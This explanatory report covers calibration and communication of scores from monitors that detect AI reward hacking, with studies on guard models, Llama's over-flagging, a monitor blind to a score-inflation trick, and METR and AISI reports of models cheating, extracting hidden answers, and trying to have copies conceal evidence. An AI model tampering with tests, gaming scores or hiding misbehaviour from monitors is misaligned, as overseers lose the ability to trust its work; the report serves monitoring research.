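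*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined public datasets of reward hacking and tested detectors on 5,021 examples from six of them, including METR's MALT. One detector was a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose score was the probability it gave to answering "yes". On a dataset in which models solve arithmetic puzzles and can weaken the script that checks their answers, it ranked the examples well, with an AUROC of 0.969. But its scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.282, and a threshold of 0.5 classified only 76% of the examples correctly.

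Training can improve a detector's ranking while making its probabilities worse. Quan and colleagues trained the same model on five of the datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the Brier score worsened from 0.180 to 0.190. The log loss, which is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to what really happened, rose from 0.550 to 1.373. Confident errors raise log loss sharply. A real case rated at 10% adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged, and one rated at 0.1% adds 6.9. ECE improved slightly, from 0.213 to 0.192, so a team that tracked only AUROC and ECE would have missed the worsening in Brier score and log loss.

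### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. A developer can compute a score from these probabilities if they are available, but companies that sell access to their models often hide them. If a detector must answer "safe" or "unsafe", and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This score measures how strongly the model favours "unsafe" over "safe", but the calculation doesn't ensure that 80% of cases with that score are actually unsafe.

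The alternative, which works with any model, is to ask it for a number. Quan and colleagues asked six commercially available models for a percentage, and the AUROC of the answers ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The percentages were not comparable across models. At a threshold of 50%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the honest examples, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%.

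A score's meaning also depends on the wording of the prompt. *RH-Detect* prompts the model for the probability that the user would want the transcript flagged as a potential reward hack. Someone who worries about cheating may well want to see a transcript with a 20% chance of containing it, so a model could correctly answer 90%. A reviewer who read that answer as the probability of cheating would overestimate it.

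A developer can also run the detector several times and count how often it returns the same verdict. Four flags in five runs give a score of 0.8, which measures only how stable the verdict is.

### Temperature scaling

Detectors that compute scores from token probabilities tend to give values too close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling pulls them back towards the middle. It converts the score $s$ to log odds, divides by a constant $T$, and converts the result back to a probability:

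$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

With $T = 3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, 0.9 becomes 0.68, and 0.1 becomes 0.32. A developer finds $T$ by trying values on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest log loss. A fitted value above 1 means the detector was overconfident.

A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the value of $T$, and higher scores stay above it. The correction therefore doesn't change the order of the cases or any verdict based on a threshold of 0.5. A system with a threshold of 0.9 has to lower it to 0.68 to keep flagging the same sessions.

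Temperature scaling has only one setting, so it can't correct a detector that is biased towards one answer. Platt scaling, a similar method, computes $\sigma(a \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b)$, where the constant $b$ can shift every score up or down.

### What Safety-Flag measured

Most research on the calibration of AI detectors concerns content moderation. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The guards were mostly overconfident, and several gave more than half their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. On prompts written to defeat safety training, the guard WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score (a combination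 of recall and precision) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) extended this work to general-purpose models. The benchmark combines seven existing test sets, which cover harmful responses, safe prompts that sound dangerous, moral judgements, attempts to trick a model, unsafe requests, offensive dialogue and prejudice against groups. Each contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The model chooses option A to flag the item or option B not to, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probabilities of A and B, then fitted one temperature per model on half the items and tested it on the other half.

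| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

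All six models were overconfident. A single fitted temperature reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change their verdicts. Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items, and only about 52% of its flags were right on a test where half the items were harmful.

Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, a difference that the average doesn't show. The model flagged nearly everything with high confidence, so it was right about the harmful items and wrong about most of the others. Most items in ordinary use are harmless, so its overall ECE there would approach 0.73. OLMo had the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. It would look better calibrated in ordinary use than on the benchmark while still missing more than half of the harmful content.

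For all six models, the model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its raw token probabilities. But the token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and after temperature scaling they were also better calibrated than stated confidence for every model except OLMo. Agreement among five repeated answers separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well than token probabilities in every case.

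Hu then tested whether confidence could be used to choose which items people review. Setting aside the least confident half of the items for reviewers lowered the error rate on the remaining half for every model, from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma. In percentage points, the smallest improvement was OLMo's, from 32.2% to 24.7%, and the largest was Mistral's, from 25.5% to 12.0%. Temperature scaling does not change these results because it leaves the items in the same order of confidence.

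Human review helped more when more of a model's errors were among its less confident verdicts. The error rates imply that about 38% of OLMo's errors were in the more confident half of its verdicts, which no reviewer would see, compared with 16% of Qwen2.5-32B's. Reviewing the other half would also be a lot of work, at 50,000 sessions a day for the software company. When reviewers took only the least confident fifth, Gemma's error rate on the remaining verdicts was 12.6%. These figures count only the verdicts left to the machine, so they exclude any mistakes by reviewers.

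Hu compared four dedicated guards on the same items, excluding the moral judgements. Their false alarm rates ranged from 4% to 19%, against an average of 33% for the general models, and the guards were better calibrated on average. One guard, ShieldGemma, missed half the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

*Safety-Flag* can't show how well calibrated today's frontier models are. Its six main models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and all were more than a year and a half old when the study appeared. A newer reference model, gpt-5.4-mini, doesn't expose its token probabilities, so it has no comparable ECE. The items are also short English texts, while the company's monitor processes long agent transcripts.

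The small models were also sensitive to details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters labelling the two options, OLMo's false alarm rate on the moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%. A temperature fitted with one version of a prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

More recent work suggests that guards are still overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but give less reliable confidence than a guard built on a different kind of language model. It also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. This count is a useful addition to ECE because a system that escalates only doubtful cases will never catch those errors.

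For larger general models, the closest evidence comes from quiz questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Guessing every time and stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing, and the fairly new Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367.

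Some large models can state sensible probabilities when asked, though a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will. But a quiz question with four options has an obvious starting point of 25%, whereas a transcript doesn't show how rare tampering is. A detector that isn't given that rate has to use an assumed one.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The assumption is usually too high. Developers fit and test detectors on sets where about half the cases are real, as in *Safety-Flag* and most of the sources in *RH-Detect*, and scores that are calibrated there are wrong wherever real cases are rarer. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the correction. A calibrated score $s$ from a set with base rate $\pi_0$ implies a likelihood ratio, which can then multiply the odds at the new base rate $\pi_1$:

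$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} \times \frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}$$

A score of 0.9 from a balanced set corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and because the base rate there was 50%, the likelihood ratio is also 9. At the company's base rate, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 499, so the corrected odds are 9 to 499, or about 0.018. The probability that the case is real is 1.8%.

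| Score on a balanced set | Probability at a 2% base rate | Probability at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 67% |

At the 0.2% base rate, a case is more likely real than not only if its score exceeds 0.998. Correcting for the base rate lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.002. Temperature scaling on the balanced set can't do this because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Neither adjustment changes the order of the cases.

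A detector's overconfidence must be corrected before its score is adjusted for the base rate. A model as overconfident as Llama-3.1-8B might give a score of 0.9999. Adjusting that score directly for a 0.2% base rate gives a probability of 95%. Applying Llama's fitted temperature of 9 first reduces the score to 0.74, and the adjusted probability is then about 0.6%. At low base rates, the result depends almost entirely on whether the most extreme scores are justified, and checking that requires a test set with many cases.

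The formula also requires the new base rate, which the company doesn't know. A method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 estimates it from unlabelled scores. The method starts with a guess, corrects every score, uses the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. For a rare risk, it has the same weakness as working backwards from the number of flags.

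### When the cases themselves change

Correcting for the base rate assumes that only the proportion of real cases has changed, and that real and harmless cases each look the same as they did in the test set. This assumption is often wrong. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary people's messages to chatbots. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another such collection.

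A change of that size would lower the precision of the software company's monitor. If the monitor's false alarm rate doubled from 2% to 4%, precision would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%, and at 3.6 times the original rate it would be 2.4%. This would happen even with the same program and threshold, and correcting for the base rate would not fix it, because the likelihood ratio itself would have changed.

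The share of real cases that a detector misses can also change between datasets. With the threshold at 50% throughout, four of the models that Quan and colleagues tested caught a share of real cases that was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in two datasets of long agent transcripts than in the other four datasets. The datasets differ in several ways, so length may not be the cause. For guards that judge a chatbot's responses, calibration can also depend on the chatbot. Liu and colleagues found that one guard's ECE ranged from 5.8% to 39.4% depending on which model had written the responses.

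A second model that judges the detector's reliability can also be miscalibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail, a filter on an AI system's inputs or outputs, has decided correctly. On datasets not used in training, the best combination had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

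Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no procedure can use old labels and unlabelled new data to guarantee calibration on new cases. For example, two companies could have identical transcripts and scores, but at one of them users often approve changes to test files in a separate chat. Fewer of the changes at that company would then be tampering, and the data would not show the difference. For some such pairs, any procedure must have a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of the two.

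The remedy is to calibrate the detector on labelled examples from the setting where it runs, and sometimes a few are enough. Afrin and Shihab had 13 language models judge whether answers were correct across eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summaries. Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on only 16 labelled examples from the new task.

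Sixteen labels are too few for a rare risk. Right and wrong answers were both common in those tasks, but 16 random sessions at the software company would have a 97% chance of containing no tampering. The company's best source of labels is the alerts its reviewers already close, since these include nearly all the real cases it can find. It could group these alerts by score and calculate the share that were real. With the figures assumed earlier, about 38% of the sessions that scored 10 would involve real tampering, compared with 6% of those that scored between 7 and 9.

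An alert could then show that percentage instead of the score. The table corrects for both overconfidence and the base rate without requiring an estimate of either. It also reflects the company's own sessions. It can't cover scores below the threshold, because nobody reviews those, and it goes out of date when the monitor, the agents or their work change.

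## How well supported the probability itself is

Suppose each of the company's alerts shows the share of similar past alerts that were real. An alert about a coding agent shows 60% because reviewers have closed 3,000 similar alerts and found that 1,800 were real. The company then starts using a new kind of agent on its databases. At the end of the first day, an alert about the database agent also shows 60%, because reviewers have closed five similar alerts and found that three were real.

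The two alerts have the same percentage, but the evidence is stronger for the coding agent's. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. It runs from about 58% to 62% for the coding agent and from about 23% to 88% for the database agent. The alerts therefore differ in analytic confidence, which is how well supported a stated probability is, as distinct from how high it is.

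### Probability and confidence as separate scales

The economist John Maynard Keynes made this distinction early in the twentieth century. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he warned in his *General Theory* against relying on matters that are "very uncertain". In a footnote, he added that he did not mean "very improbable" and referred to his earlier work on the weight of arguments. Weight is the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. If reviewers close 45 more of the database agent's alerts, the weight rises whatever they find. The share of alerts that are real stays at 60% if 27 of the 45 are real, and falls to 32% if only 13 are.

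*Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* describes Jochen Runde's objection to Keynes's assumption that relevant evidence always adds weight. Runde argues that new evidence can reveal that we know less than we thought. For example, the company might learn that its reviewers had copied the monitor's verdict on most of the 3,000 coding alerts. That should lower the company's confidence in the 60%, even if it gives no reason to think the true share is higher or lower.

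US intelligence analysts must state both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. This requirement is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts who use a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. A reader of "we have high confidence that tampering is likely" could easily take "high" as a description of the probability.

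The rule has not ended the confusion. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level, and that many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also argues that the two scales can't be fully independent, because the same facts about sources and assumptions affect both. The paper describes as nonsensical a judgement that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, made with only low confidence. An analyst with so little evidence has no grounds for a probability near 100%.

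The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) restricts when its authors may give a probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, base confidence on the evidence, how consistent it is, and how far experts agree. They warn readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. Authors may state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they describe the evidence and agreement instead. They also may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, since the phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%.

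*Uncertainty* (2022) describes the IPCC as still using two scales. But Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

For the database alert, an intelligence analyst could report 60% and state separately that confidence is low, while an IPCC author would withhold the percentage. The intelligence approach suits alerts better because a rough number helps reviewers decide which ones to open first. The number should come with its range or the count of cases behind it, so that nobody mistakes an estimate based on five reviews for one based on 3,000.

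### Whether one probability is enough

Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief may object that a single number already contains all the uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that 90% or 30% of the database agent's alerts are real. The probability that any one alert is real is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. That figure already includes the reviewer's doubts about the monitor, so a separate confidence level seems to count them twice.

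The objection holds for a single decision that can't wait. If the company must suspend an agent now or let it run, and the consequences of each choice are the same for the coding agent and the database agent, a 60% probability supports the same choice for both. Cutting the database agent's figure to 40% because confidence is low would be a mistake, unless the 60% were a raw score that nobody had yet adjusted for the monitor's weaknesses.

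A figure of 60% doesn't show how much it should change when new evidence arrives. If the next alert is false, the coding agent's share of correct alerts falls from 60% to 59.98%, while the database agent's falls from 60% to 50%. Ten more reviews could change how the company treats the database agent's alerts but would barely affect the coding agent's figure, so the company has more to gain from further checks on the database agent.

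The difference also matters when alerts accumulate. Out of 100 new coding alerts, the company can expect roughly 50 to 70 to be real. Out of 100 database alerts, anywhere from about 20 to 90 could plausibly be real, because an error in the estimated share affects all 100 at once. A manager deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know these ranges, which "60%" on each alert doesn't show.

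### Small samples

A perfect test result can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the company tries a new detector on 300 harmless sessions and it flags none of them. If the true false alarm rate is $f$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-f)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The test is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

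At a rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 998 false alarms a day on the company's 99,800 harmless sessions. If it also caught 90% of the 200 real cases, its precision would be 180 / 1,178, or about 15%. If the false alarm rate were really zero, precision would be 100%. To rule out a precision below 50% with the same 95% confidence, the company would need a random sample of about 1,660 harmless sessions from its ordinary work, with no false alarms.

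Real cases are usually scarcer than harmless ones, so estimates of the miss rate tend to be rougher than estimates of the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, measured on 52 actions, has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 attempts to exploit a score (interval 39% to 84%) and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures (interval 1% to 15%). Even if the true catch rate were 9 in 14, the range of possible false alarm rates would put the detector's precision between about 1% and 11% at the company's base rate.

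### Unfamiliar cases

Larger samples don't help if they leave out the kind of case the detector is now scoring. A trained classifier can give an extreme score to a case unlike any it learned from, because the score measures how far the case lies from the line between harmful and harmless examples, not how many examples were nearby.

For instance, a simple classifier might count the test files $k$ that a session changes and output $\sigma(2k-2)$. Suppose no session in its training data changed more than two test files. A session that changes two files gets a score of 0.88. If the database agent regenerates four test files as part of its normal work, its sessions get 0.998. That is higher than the score of any training session, even though the classifier had no labelled examples of sessions that changed so many test files.

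A prompted language model can be just as confident in the other direction. The agents in *Hacking or Just Failing?* had to match orders with delivery records, and they saw a score equal to the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. One way to inflate the score was to add orders that the task didn't require and complete those too. None of the monitors' prompts mentioned this trick. Gemini, one of the monitors, gave each of the first five scripted examples a suspicion score of 0.10 or less, and it flagged none of 25 more in a repeat of the experiment. It usually described the extra orders accurately but classed the episode as unfinished work, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

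A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better. With one of its prompts and a full log of the agent's actions, it flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 honest comparisons. But every one of its explanations falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list. Its perfect record on this trick is therefore weak evidence that it would catch another. A reviewer should have less confidence in a score, even an extreme one, when the agent, the task or the suspected behaviour was absent from the detector's tests.

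### Disputed labels

Error rates also depend on what counts as a real case. To label cases consistently, the same study used a program that replayed each agent's actions, checked for known exploits, undid any it found, and recalculated the score. This could distinguish episodes that looked the same from outside. In three scripted examples, the agent completed half of the orders correctly but received a perfect score. One agent had made honest mistakes, one had marked unfinished orders complete, and one had removed unfinished orders from its list. Undoing the exploits lowered the scores of the two manipulative agents to 50%, while the honest agent's score stayed at 100%.

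Even these labels have a limit. They describe behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that they can't distinguish deliberate gaming from confusion.

Measurements can also conflict because different investigators create different cases. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario to draw out some behaviour in a target model. Judge models then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The target Grok 4.5 averaged 1.70 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, and 4.78 when Grok 4.5 itself was the auditor.

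Each average covers 20 runs scored by the same three judges, and the 95% intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The set-up mattered even more than the auditor. The average fell to 1.32 when Slater and colleagues gave the Grok auditor an existing codebase to draw on, and rose to 9.07 when they gave it transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related test and a summary of that test. Each figure may be accurate for the scenarios behind it, but none is Grok's general rate of reward hacking.

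The judges didn't fully agree with each other either. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 for the three behaviours studied. Slater and colleagues collected no human judgements, so it is unclear which judge came closest to what people would have concluded.

When a dispute can't be settled, an evaluator can report the result under each reasonable treatment. METR (2026) did this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

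| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. If METR had published only that result, readers would have seen an interval with an upper limit of 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates. The interval accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the choice of how to count cheating. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals.

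The company can do the same with its alerts. If reviewers close 40 alerts and find 10 real, 20 false and 10 disputed, precision is 25% if the disputed ones count as false, 33% if the company leaves them out and 50% if they count as real. Reporting all three figures shows that better agreement on what counts as tampering would improve the estimate more than a few more reviews would.

### What an agent did and what it intended

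Many disputes about labels are really about intent. The history of the test file can establish that the agent in the invoice session changed the expected total, but establishing that it meant to hide a fault requires different evidence.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, distinguish the two in their method, if not in their vocabulary. They rerun a test's grading program on an agent's saved work and compare the result with the agent's claim of success. If the work fails again, they call the claim a lie, but they specify that this means the report was false, "not that the agent knew it was". A reader who sees only the word "lie" will probably assume the agent knew. If the grading program can't be rerun, they mark the claim as unconfirmed, so a missing check doesn't count for or against the agent.

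The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated environments. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

That caution is sensible because the obvious evidence about intent was unreliable. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called the action permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. Their visible reasoning was often no more helpful. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of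 cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is much stronger evidence that it understood the rule.

A report should give the act and the intent separate probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for something similar when one finding depends on another. If there is a 90% chance that the agent tampered with the test, and a 50% chance that any tampering was deliberate, the probability of deliberate tampering is 45%. The evidence for the 50% may also be much weaker than the evidence for the 90%.

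### What silence shows

How much the absence of a flag shows depends on the miss rate $m$ and the false alarm rate $f$. Silence multiplies the odds that a case is real by

$$\frac{P(\text{no flag} \mid R)}{P(\text{no flag} \mid H)} = \frac{m}{1-f}$$

For the company's monitor this ratio is 0.10 / 0.98, so silence cuts the odds of tampering to about a tenth of what they were. If the monitor misses every instance of some new trick, as Gemini did with the extra orders, $m$ is 1 and the ratio is about 1.02. Silence then provides almost no evidence about whether that trick was used, even if the monitor's average miss rate is low.

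AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. The monitor, a language model, checked the records of AISI's cyber tests and found attempted cheating by all five models tested. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

As with the counts from real coding sessions, false alarms could make the measured rate higher than the true one. If the monitor caught all cheating but also flagged 2% of honest runs, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 12%. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which makes such an overestimate less likely. AISI estimated the miss rate from cheating that people had found by hand, so its estimate, like Anthropic's, leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

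Reviewing a run gives better grounds for calling it clean than the absence of an alert does. In a separate incident, AISI responded to an alert and found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real public project. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and identified 19 cases in 10 of them. That review supports calling the other 112 runs clean, although the reviewers could have missed something too.

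The absence of flags is hardest to interpret when a model may have learned to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR also welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its visible reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

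METR would be more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean that models were hiding misbehaviour better rather than behaving better, since the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR says that ruling out concealment would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in a conventional pre-release test.

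## Stating confidence in words, numbers and colours

The software company now has a figure for its alerts, 8.3%, and an idea of how well supported it is. It still has to present that figure to a reviewer who may spend a minute on each alert. US intelligence agencies faced the same problem in March 1951, when they reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the CIA board that had approved the wording. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

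Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. They reserved "possible", with no adjectives attached, for things that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, complained that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded only that many readers are poets too and will miss a meaning the writer has carefully defined.

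The agencies eventually adopted a table anyway. ODNI's directive ICD 203 requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
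| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A probability of 8.3% is "very unlikely" in this table and "almost certainly not" in Kent's. Either phrase would correctly describe the company's alerts, and either would probably persuade a reviewer to close them. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly than a recommendation. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, cite an experiment that used two phrases to which a separate group had given the same numerical probability. Almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose success was "quite uncertain".

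Kent noticed this in his own table. A 30% chance of something important is worth knowing about, but writers who follow the table and call it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than they intend. The same problem arises in describing an 8.3% chance that a coding agent is hiding faults in customers' invoices.

### What readers take the words to mean

The best evidence on how people interpret such tables comes from studies of climate reports. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors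 had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could click a button to open the IPCC's table. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term, and one of them saw a narrower range than the IPCC's.

Without printed numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, and most of these erred towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%. Printing the numbers cut the share of estimates outside the ranges to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%. Even so, at least half of the people who saw that "very unlikely" meant below 10% still answered 17% or more.

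The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of them to get enough negative terms, which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been" warming. A volunteer who lost track of the negatives could easily have answered at the wrong end of the scale. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

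*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey that found the same pattern, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the ranges in the text helped. Wintle and colleagues report average agreement with the guidelines of 40% with printed ranges and 27% with a link to the table, which people opened about one time in eight.

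Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar test on the ICD 203 terms. They gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports, in one of four formats, and measured how far the range each person gave for a term overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If someone thinks it means 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

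| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the term | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Only about half the people given a link or a mouse-over ever used it. A company that explains its risk levels on a help page should expect a similar share of its reviewers to open it.

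These experiments measure whether readers recover the number the writer had in mind, which they can do well by copying the number in brackets. They don't show that readers will make better decisions. They are still strong evidence against using the words alone, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the research literature supports the same conclusion.

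Another option is to redefine the terms to match what people already think they mean. Budescu describes a version of the IPCC's table built from American readers' answers. When the researchers applied it to British and Australian answers, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%, roughly what printing the official numbers achieved. A company could do this for its own reviewers, but would have to repeat it as staff changed.

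### One probability in six forms

The company has options besides a word or a percentage, such as a range. If its figure comes from 200 reviewed alerts, of which 17 were real, the estimate is 8.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%.

| Form | Text in the alert | What a reader may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal term | Tampering is very unlikely | There is no need to open the session |
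| Percentage | 8.3% chance of tampering | Someone has measured the chance to a tenth of a point |
| Range | 5% to 13% chance of tampering | The true figure can't lie outside the range |
| Frequency | 1 in 12 such flags is real | This session is a typical one |
| Coloured level | Green | The session is safe |
| Likelihood ratio | A flag is 45 times as likely if the agent tampered | The odds of tampering are 45 to 1 |

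The last error is the largest, since odds of 45 to 1 would mean a probability of 98%.

The frequency works best as the main line of an alert. It doesn't sound like advice to close the alert, and reviewers can use it to predict what a day's work will be like. It also specifies the group it describes, so the reader can ask whether that group is the right one. For flags that scored below 10, like the invoice session's, the figure is only about 1 in 17, so the company should use the narrowest group with enough reviews.

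A range helps when the reader needs to know how firm the figure is. Readers seem to notice its width. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrow ranges beside "very likely" gave ranges of their own about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range.

### Probable or severe

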